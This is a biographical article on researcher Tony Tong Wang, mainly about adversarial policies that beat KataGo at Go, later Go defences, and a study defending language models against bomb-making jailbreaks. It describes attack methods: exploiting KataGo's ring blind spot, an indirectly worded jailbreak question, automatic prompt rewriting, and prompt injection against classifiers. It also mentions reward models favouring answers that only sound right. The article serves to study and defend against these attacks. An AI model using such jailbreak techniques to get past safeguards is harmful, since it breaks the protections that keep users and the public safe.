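# The career and research of Tony Tong Wang

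## Education, funding and collaborators

Tony Tong Wang, who also publishes as Tony T. Wang, is a computer scientist who did doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and works mainly on how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. He became known in AI research for a result about the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, his joint first author Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. Amateurs can beat the winning program, which defeats KataGo only by getting it to blunder. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professional players used it for practice and analysis, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

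### Four terms

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Ordinary test scores don't measure this, because they average over typical inputs. An image classifier can match people on everyday photographs and still mislabel a picture that an attacker has altered slightly. Wang and Gleave's team wanted to know whether a system that gets much better on average also gets safer in the worst case. Go seemed a good place to look for this effect, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and so always trained against an opponent that was trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play also provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

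An adversarial policy is a program trained to make one particular opponent fail, not to play well in general. (A policy is the rule a program uses to pick its next action.) The attacking program is called the adversary, and the fixed program it trains against is called the victim. During the game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Gleave had used the same kind of attack in 2020 with Michael Dennis, Sergey Levine, Stuart Russell and two others, but against simulated robots whose skill was well below human level.

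An adversary that beats KataGo might simply be the better Go player, so the team looked for a third player who loses to KataGo but beats the adversary. Wang served as the third player. The project's page *Human games* records that Wang, a novice at Go, convincingly beat the adversary. The page also describes a flaw in the test. The adversary chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would play like KataGo with almost no search, but Wang did not play that way.

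Adversarial training means training a system on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. It helps image classifiers somewhat but requires a lot of computing. KataGo's developers tried a mild form of it in December 2022, when they began 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the team's attack was already under way. The method may not protect a system against attacks its developers didn't include, and an attacker can look for those.

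Finetuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, is the usual way to fit a general language model to a particular job. It changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), on which Wang is joint first author with Avichal Goel, uses the term "weight diff" for that change. Attackers can also use finetuning. After KataGo's developers retrained it, Wang's team finetuned their adversary against the new version.

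### MIT and FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a research organisation that worked with Wang on Go, describes Wang on an undated author page, *Tony Wang*, as a PhD student in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), advised by Nir Shavit. The papers fit that description. Shavit co-authored Wang's 2023 paper on learning from small amounts of data and the 2025 paper on weight diffs, and the Go team thanked Shavit for support and high-level feedback. Wang gave MIT as an affiliation on the Go paper in 2022 and again in October 2025, so the connection lasted nearly three years at least.

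The documents don't mention an earlier degree or say when Wang started or completed the doctorate. The bibliography page *Tony T. Wang* has a category for doctoral theses but lists none. Such databases can be incomplete, so this doesn't establish whether Wang has finished. The FAR.AI page also lists "NIST", the usual abbreviation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under Wang's name, without a job title or date. This could refer to a job, a visiting post or a looser affiliation, so Wang's role there and current post are unknown.

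There is also no account of how Wang came to work on robustness and safety. Wang's fairly long comments on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, are about the research itself, such as the scoring rules in Go or how much one can hope to understand about a language model's internals. The earliest listed paper is already about the Go attack. Dennis had constructed a board position that caused trouble for KataGo, and this inspired the team to pursue the attack.

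*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* had eleven authors, and Wang was the only one from MIT. Gleave, Tom Tseng, Kellin Pelrine, Nora Belrose and Joseph Miller belonged to FAR.AI. Gleave founded and runs FAR.AI, which he describes on a web page for the paper as a non-profit that incubates new research agendas in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of the other five authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, with which Gleave was also affiliated.

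The paper's contributions note describes how the team divided the main work. Wang invented and programmed the central algorithm, a search method by which the adversary picks its moves while predicting KataGo's replies. He also ran and analysed many of the experiments. Gleave managed the project, wrote the core of the text and suggested training the adversary against successively stronger versions of KataGo. Tseng tested the adversary against other Go programs and ran many of the evaluations. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed the adversary's strategy and then used it by hand to beat several programs.

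Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) presented an early form of the work, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, when the adversary could win only by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. The stronger version appeared under a different title at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The bibliography page lists the two separately, so its eleven entries for 2022 to 2025 cover ten distinct pieces of work. Wang stayed with the FAR.AI group for the follow-up on defences, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists its authors as Tseng, Euan McLean, Pelrine, Wang and Gleave.

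### Funding

Wang had two sources of personal funding, according to the papers. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, a biomedical research institute, supported Wang during the work on the Go attack and the 2023 work on learning from small amounts of data. By the time of the weight-diff paper, a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship supported Wang. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge a Lightspeed grant and a grant of computing time from MIT AI Alignment, a campus group, but these went to the project rather than to Wang personally.

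The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes the Buterin fellowship as support for doctoral students who plan to work on AI existential safety, or who are already enrolled and would otherwise lack the money to do so. The institute defines the field as research on how AI could cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and technical work that could make such an outcome very unlikely. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, counts if it helps predict whether a system would behave catastrophically in new circumstances. Making AI more capable or preventing smaller accidents, such as car crashes, does not count by itself.

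Under the terms for the 2025 round, a fellow receives five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year for living expenses at a university in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Fellows must give half their gross pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build human-level or stronger AI without pushing for binding regulation. It is unclear whether Wang's award carried this condition, because his paper doesn't give the year of the award. The institute's list of grant winners includes several of Wang's co-authors, among them Yawen Duan from the Go project and Stephen Casper of MIT, but not Wang. The list is probably incomplete, and the acknowledgement in Wang's paper is better evidence of his award.

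### Papers outside robustness

The 2023 paper on small amounts of data came out of Shavit's group at MIT. Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023), in *Cliff-Learning*, studied how quickly a model's mistakes decline as it sees more examples of a new task. Earlier research had found that with plenty of data the error follows a power law,

$$\text{error}(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + E,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results, and $E$ is the error that remains however much data one adds. Wang and colleagues looked at the other end of the curve, where data are scarce and the model has already learned a great deal from some other source. There the error often fell faster than any power law allows. They called these steep stretches cliffs.

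Their clearest example starts from CLIP, a model that had already learned to match images with captions. They kept the model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories. The error dropped steeply until it reached the human level, and the process needed about a thousandth of the data that a model trained from scratch would. But when they used the same method on photographs of house numbers, the error followed a curve much closer to an ordinary power law.

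The proposed explanation is that cliffs appear when a learner's built-in assumptions match the task. For example, if a linear relationship has $d$ unknown coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit fewer than $d$ examples, so the data can't determine which is correct. With $d$ independent, noise-free examples, a learner that assumes a linear relationship recovers it exactly, and the error drops to zero. A learner that copies the answer of the nearest known example makes no such assumption and improves slowly. Wang and colleagues then produced a softer cliff in a neural network trained on smooth, repeating patterns by penalising rapid oscillations in its output. In theory, 25 examples are enough to determine the pattern they used, and the cliff appeared at about that number.

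That last experiment is weaker than it looks because the team used a separate set of 512 examples to decide when to stop training and left them out of the count. They disclose this and expect that a better stopping rule could use fewer examples, but they did not show it. The CLIP result doesn't have this problem because the simple classifier needed no stopping rule. But it depends on the vast amount of data used to pretrain CLIP, and the team leaves open whether a large model could ever learn this fast from scratch.

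The bibliography page also lists a 2025 article by Wang in the journal *Neural Networks*, "A connectomics-driven analysis reveals novel characterization of border regions in mouse visual cortex". Its title indicates that it applies connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, to the edges of the brain area that handles vision in mice.

Wang had a smaller role in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what was then the main method for making language models behave as their developers want. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then finetune the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey has 32 authors, and its contributions note lists Wang among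 the 25 who helped write and plan it. The note doesn't attribute passages to individual authors.

Casper and colleagues sort the method's problems into tractable ones, which a better version of the method could solve, and fundamental ones, which call for a different method. Careless mistakes by tired raters are tractable. One fundamental problem is that people cannot reliably judge work that is too hard for them. In one experiment the survey cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Another fundamental problem is that the reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always true or good, so training can favour an answer that only sounds right. Casper and colleagues concede that the line between the two categories is not sharp, and it rests more on their judgement than on any measurement.

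They conclude that developers should treat human feedback as one safeguard among several and disclose details of their training to the public or to auditors. They also note that the method had not made language models resistant to jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. For this they recommend adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that break a model and training against them. By mid-2023, Wang's Go team had already found a way around the first attempt to defend KataGo this way.

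## The attack on the Go program KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling all of them. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few bonus points for moving second. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), an explainer that Wang co-wrote, begins with the program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. KataGo has a similar design to AlphaGo.

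### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as good as a weak professional when it plays from the policy network alone.

Tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move, makes it far stronger. KataGo builds up a tree of continuations one step at a time, and each step is a visit. To pick the line to extend, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

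$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the $N(c)$ positions the search has examined after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for $c$, $N$ is the number of positions examined from the current position, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far, while the right-hand term favours plausible moves that the search has barely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the reply that is worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo favours the move it has examined most.

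The team estimates that KataGo overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits per move, and that at 512 it is more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player. They got these figures by chaining together results between programs, which assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin. That assumption fails in the case the paper describes, but it is more reasonable for programs that are all trying to play well.

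Besides making legal moves, the adversary can run a copy of KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it can't read the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access. The team also tracked how much computation the attack used, because otherwise simply training KataGo for longer would count as an attack.

### Wang's search algorithm

The board position from Dennis that inspired the project is a win for Black, who can always join two groups when White tries to separate them. Yet KataGo loses as Black 40% of the time when it plays itself from there. Duan studied this position and ran some of the first experiments. But an attacker in a real game can't choose the starting position, so the team needed a program that could lead KataGo into positions it would misplay, starting from the opening move.

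Wang invented the search algorithm for this attack, A-MCTS-S (Adversarial Monte Carlo Tree Search: Sample). Dennis contributed high-level ideas, including some on adapting the search. When KataGo practises against itself, its search can use its own network to predict the opponent's moves, because both players are the same. An adversary trained by ordinary self-play would predict KataGo's moves as if KataGo played like the adversary. A-MCTS-S deals with this flaw.

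Training starts from a small network with random weights, which plays repeatedly against a frozen KataGo. The adversary runs a search on each of its turns, with 600 visits in the main experiments. At positions in the tree where the adversary is to move, the search uses the formula above with the adversary's own network. Where KataGo is to move, the search samples a reply from the probabilities KataGo's policy network gives for that position. The averages and counts leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there. The adversary's network learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to copy KataGo. Its policy network learns to predict the result of the search, and its value network learns to predict who wins.

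Suppose a trap wins the game, worth +1, if KataGo makes a particular bad reply, and loses the game, worth −1, if KataGo makes any other. Say KataGo's policy network makes the bad reply 90% of the time. The trap is then worth

$$0.9\times(+1) + 0.1\times(-1) = 0.8,$$

and the adversary should set it. A search that expected the bad reply only 10% of the time would value the same trap at −0.8 and avoid it. These numbers are made up, but they show why the adversary can discover moves that would be terrible against a sensible opponent.

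The prediction is accurate only for a KataGo that doesn't search. A variant called A-MCTS-R runs a full search for KataGo at each of its moves in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The team therefore used it mostly to check how much the attack would gain from better predictions. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues also built a search around the opponent's network and beat a private copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, in 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits. The basic idea was therefore not unique to Wang, and the team names its experiments, which went up to 10 million visits, as its main contribution.

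A network with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong KataGo and has little to learn from, so Pogrebniak programmed the curriculum Gleave had suggested. KataGo's developers publish snapshots from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to the next once it won more than half its games. After the adversary reached the strongest snapshot, the curriculum could also increase the number of visits KataGo used, and the win-rate threshold rose to 75%.

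### The pass-adversary

The first successful program, the pass-adversary, takes one corner of the board and scatters stones through the area that KataGo surrounds. Human players would call the scattered stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer's scoring rules, KataGo scores no points for an empty region that also borders the adversary's stones, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

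The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game. Belrose then programmed a rule that lets KataGo pass only when passing can't change the result, and the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

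KataGo without search is fairly easy to beat with tricks of this sort. Belrose also wrote a script that plays random legal moves as close to the edge as possible, and it won 45% of its games as White. Results against KataGo with search would mean more, but the early claims about them did not hold up. The preprint appeared in November 2022 with "Professional-Level" in its title. Wang and colleagues reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with near-superhuman search in one workshop abstract, and a rate above 80% in another.

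KataGo's creator, David Wu, could reproduce the early passing only without search. Even a tiny amount of search stopped it, according to a report in the LessWrong discussion of the preprint by Wang and colleagues. The team later repeated its tests with settings closer to those of real matches. The pass-adversary won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits and could no longer exploit it at 32. With A-MCTS-R, the win rate was 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The final results therefore show little more than an attack on KataGo's policy network.

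Go players also complained about the scoring. At the end of a game, people agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and by that convention KataGo had won. Several commenters in the same discussion wrongly thought the team had judged KataGo by rules it had never learned. Its developers had trained it under many rule sets, including the one used in these games, and the network receives the current rules as an input. These rules remove dead stones only inside territory whose surrounding groups would survive any number of enemy moves in a row, and KataGo's groups would not have survived. One critic withdrew the objection after looking up that definition.

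Wang also replied to the critics. In a comment collected on the page *Tony Wang*, he conceded that the adversary won "via a technicality" but argued that the exploit was genuine because KataGo's training had covered that technicality. Another commenter answered that such positions may have been too rare in training for KataGo to learn from them. The policy network is also only meant to propose moves, and a little search corrects the mistake. This version of the objection is stronger, and the repeated tests support it. Pelrine also questioned the scoring in a Reddit thread on the preprint by Wang and colleagues. After Gleave explained the rule, Pelrine thought the evidence pointed to more than a rules exploit.

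### The cyclic-adversary

The team then left the passing rule switched on and trained a new adversary from random weights. This adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones, so the dispute about dead stones no longer matters. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary makes a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones form a closed ring, or cycle, around the inner group, and the adversary captures the ring by filling its liberties.

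Pelrine analysed one such game move by move. The adversary began a small, apparently dead group at move 20, started to encircle KataGo's stones at move 74 and made their capture certain at move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved those stones with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

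| KataGo's settings | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, passing restricted | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, passing restricted | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, unmodified | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, unmodified | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, unmodified | 50 | 72% |

The games against unmodified KataGo matter because the passing rule creates its own weakness. In some positions, whoever plays next in a shared corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass, but the rule forces KataGo to play. Another adversary the team trained learned to win this way and lost to unmodified KataGo, while the cyclic-adversary beats KataGo with or without the rule.

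The result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in those games to finish them in a reasonable time, which tends to weaken it slightly for a given number of visits. Still, 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and with that much search KataGo should almost never lose to a beginner.

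Training the cyclic-adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It played fewer than 2% as many games, but each game against a deeply searching KataGo takes a lot of computing to generate. An earlier snapshot, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against the restricted KataGo at 4,096 visits.

When the attack was still limited to passing, Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* quoted the team as saying that search "may be a viable defense" if nobody found attacks that worked better against it. The team found one within months. More search does help KataGo. Pelrine picked ten positions in which it had thrown away a win at 1,600 visits, and in eight of them it found a winning move at 500,000. But the adversary also improved during its curriculum, setting traps that took more moves to close and were therefore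 harder to find by looking ahead. In five positions from games against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time when given a billion visits.

The retitled preprint appeared in January 2023. An early version reported a 77.6% win rate against unmodified KataGo at 2,048 visits. The team then trained the adversary against deeper search and reported a win rate above 97% in the conference paper that July. Later revisions added the tests on other programs, Pelrine's games and a reply to KataGo's first countermeasures.

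### Why a ring of stones fools KataGo

Wu posted an explanation under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong explainer from early 2023. Each layer of KataGo's network combines information only from neighbouring points, so a count of a group's liberties has to travel along the group one step per layer. If the stones to the east have three liberties and the next stone has one of its own, the count passed west is four. This works if the group branches like a tree, but around a closed ring the count can return to where it started and include the same liberties again, making a doomed group look safe.

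Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so KataGo would have gained little by learning a more complicated method. He also found that breaking the ring usually made the error disappear, even when the inner group stayed surrounded.

Pelrine's analysis for the team fits Wu's theory. He compared pairs of positions in which moving or recolouring one or two stones broke the ring but barely changed the state of the game. KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically, and two or three channels in the network's 26th layer stood out. The team doesn't claim that these channels cause the mistake, since differences between KataGo versions appear in earlier layers too. Nobody has traced the faulty liberty count, so Wu's theory remains a good guess.

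Wang asked whether the fault lay in this type of network or in learning by self-play. A specialist in multi-agent systems had already objected that textbooks cover how simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable strategies. The team answered that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. Both explanations could be true, with self-play seldom producing large rings and the network being badly suited to learning about them from a few examples.

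### How well the adversary plays Go

Wang beat the cyclic-adversary by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, according to *Human games*, and beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points in both games. Four games by one novice are weak evidence, so the team also put the cyclic-adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

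Wang's test was flawed because the adversary modeled its opponent as playing like KataGo, and the public games had the same flaw. The team doubts that a more accurate model of human play would help the adversary much, because an attack on one snapshot of KataGo often works poorly on another.

### Other programs and human players

Tseng tested the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

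These are weak results for an attack, but Wang argued that they still reveal a flaw. He calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 in the world, but the adversary had lost to Wang, "a weak amateur". Wu's checks support Wang's argument. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions with rings, and all three misjudged the positions badly.

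Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits per move. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program from outside the team and the strongest one available there at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but the program was still ahead on points. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

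Other players have since used the same approach against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Miller built the website where the team posts its games, and Levine and Russell advised the project.

Readers of the LessWrong explainer disagreed about whether a human had really beaten KataGo, since a computer had used a lot of processing power to find the weakness. The explainer's author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess match, where most people would still credit the player with the win. Pelrine had no engine to calculate his moves, so his results show that a person can learn and adapt the general strategy that exploits the weakness. He is a very strong amateur, though, so an average player might not be able to do the same.

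## Testing defences for Go programs and language models

### KataGo's first repair

KataGo's developers began a repair in December 2022. They wrote out ring positions by hand and started some of the program's practice games from them. As Go players online found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share of practice games that started from ring positions grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. About two months after the repair began, a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reported that KataGo's move choices and win estimates had shifted dramatically in many ring positions and were still improving.

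The repair worked against the adversary that had prompted it. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Even without search, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to FAR AI. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired networks, using about half as much computing as its original training. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

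Each point of win rate took more computing than it had against the unrepaired program. The team therefore thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit, though they couldn't estimate how much more would be needed.

### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues put that hope to a harder test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which later appeared at the AAAI 2025 conference. Tseng wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. Wang, Pelrine and Gleave jointly advised the project and helped write the paper. Wang also set up the bots used to test the team's programs against people on the KGS server. A Lightspeed grant, a third source of personal funding, supported him during this work.

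The team expected Go to be one of the easier settings for building a robust system because KataGo is very strong and an attacker has few moves to choose from. Go also has one winner and one loser, so a program shouldn't have to play worse in order to resist attacks. The developers also knew which attack to stop, and it is simple enough for a person to explain to a beginner.

They used three definitions of robustness. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without searching more than the program does. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this, because an attack that needs less computing may exist. At a 50% win rate, the computing used to train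 the program is one such limit, since an identical copy would win half the games. Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more.

KataGo's main training run already included one defence, training on hand-written positions. The strongest network from December 2023 had received more than twice as much of this training as the May network, and it never lost to the original adversary. But a new ring adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The team trained another adversary from an early snapshot that hadn't yet learned to build rings, and this one exploited a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives it two stones and then has to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

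Wu discussed this "gift attack" in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. The superko rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar shapes are often harmless in ordinary games. In the positions he checked, changing the rule made no difference to the network's predictions. Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, a little more search usually exposes it. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which built bigger, longer rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

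The next defence, iterated adversarial training, had KataGo play against the adversary itself. In each of nine rounds, the team trained KataGo until its win rate against the current adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary until it won most games again or used up its computing budget. While KataGo trained, it played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. It still lost some of that skill, and the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

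Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries too. Yet the last adversary in the series won 59% of games against the last KataGo at 4,096 visits. The team also trained two adversaries outside the series, which won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits. Neither did well against deeper search, and one dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds provided some protection. All of these adversaries captured rings. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo against them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could practise on.

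For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's theory that KataGo misjudges rings partly because its network is convolutional, passing information only between neighbouring points. They replaced that network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after further training won 78% at 65,536 visits.

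| Defence | New adversary | KataGo-style program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger-ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
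| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger-ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer had only a short training run, while the adversary's total includes all the compute used for the original attack. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself. Even so, that row is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than of an attack that needs little compute.

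None of the defended programs was human-robust. Against the ring attacks, an amateur would capture the adversary's small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Pelrine also reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

The transformer result is evidence against convolution as the cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a network combining both designs resisted ring positions better but remained vulnerable. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against its equal has little incentive to explore strange positions. This fits well with the other half of Wu's theory, the shortage of examples. In his comments on the 2024 work, Wu pointed out that rings vary in size and solidity, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each group has, among other things. These features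 combine into an enormous number of situations, and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so the team still thinks that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe. They would need a much faster way to find attacks to build that collection. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning during an attack.

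### KataGo since 2024

KataGo is now moving to transformers. On 29 July 2026 its developers released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support them. According to the KataGo training site, these models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run is due to switch to them as well. Given the experiment with the vision transformer, the new design alone probably won't remove the weakness. An undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

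In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, as reported by 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin shrank the open space early and protected the lead his handicap gave him. His victory reflects KataGo's ordinary strength under those conditions and is not another case of the weakness. Finding out whether the 2026 networks are more robust would require training a new adversary against them, as Tseng's team did with the network from May 2024.

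### One forbidden subject

Developers of language models want to block a long and rather vague list of harmful requests. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), joint first authors Wang and John Hughes and their colleagues tried a much smaller problem, which was to stop a model from helping someone build a bomb while leaving its other abilities alone. They reasoned that an easier version of a problem can teach something about the hard one, and that if nobody can block one subject, blocking a whole list is unlikely to work. They chose bomb-making, a subject that developers already try to block and that a simple word filter can't handle.

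They also counted an answer as harmful only if it gave practical details well beyond Wikipedia, enough to construct a lethal device, and added technical information that the user hadn't supplied. Attackers in the study could see the models' instructions and the probabilities behind their outputs, but not their weights. Outsiders usually have less access than this to a commercial model, so a defence that worked in the study would probably work in practice.

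The team compared ordinary safety training, adversarial training and classifiers, separate models that check for harmful content. They tested seven commercial models from the Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. A set of 321 published jailbreaks failed against all of them except the two GPT-3.5 versions. But the researchers also found an indirectly worded question by hand, adjusted it for each model, and got harmful answers from all seven at least 20% of the time.

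For adversarial training, they finetuned GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks mixed with ordinary requests. An automatic method that keeps rewriting a request until it works had drawn 338 suspicious answers from the original model. Across three finetuned versions it drew one, which was a false alarm. The hand-made question still worked on all three, succeeding 10% of the time on the version trained on the smallest share of attacks, and 50% and 60% on the other two. So few answers were graded that the differences between versions may be due to chance. Tseng and colleagues found the same general pattern in Go, where training stopped attacks close to those in the data but left others working.

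Classifiers can block nearly anything if they also block harmless requests, so the team measured what share of ordinary questions each classifier would have to refuse to stop every successful jailbreak. They counted more than 5% as a failure. All five existing classifiers failed against at least one attack. The best, which used GPT-4o, resisted the hand-made question but would have had to refuse everything to stop a prompt injection, which is text an attacker writes to mislead the classifier.

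Wang and colleagues then built their own transcript classifier, which reads both the user's request and the model's answer. It first converts the exchange to capital letters and encloses it in randomly labelled tags, so that the user's text is harder to confuse with the classifier's instructions. GPT-4o then fills in a written checklist covering signs of manipulation, dangerous questions and accidental disclosures. Finally, a simple program reads the completed checklist and blocks the answer if any item is flagged or the format is wrong. An attacker who disrupts the classifier's reasoning is therefore likely to get a refusal.

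This classifier withstood the rewriting attack, the hand-made question, the prompt injection and a search for misleading strings of text, while refusing only 0.12% of ordinary questions. Members of the public found six successful attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used these to improve it. Then one of the 321 published jailbreaks beat it consistently. The classifier outputs only yes or no, with no threshold to tighten, so by the team's measure only refusing everything would stop that attack. Further changes either made it refuse too much or failed to make it more robust overall.

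The classifier's good results also deserve some caution. The team had revised the classifier's instructions in response to their own attacks, so those attacks were no longer a fresh test. When they attacked the older classifiers with automatic rewriting, the search ended once an older classifier passed an exchange that the new one flagged. They acknowledge that this can miss harmful answers that both would let through.

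### Scoring a game and judging an answer

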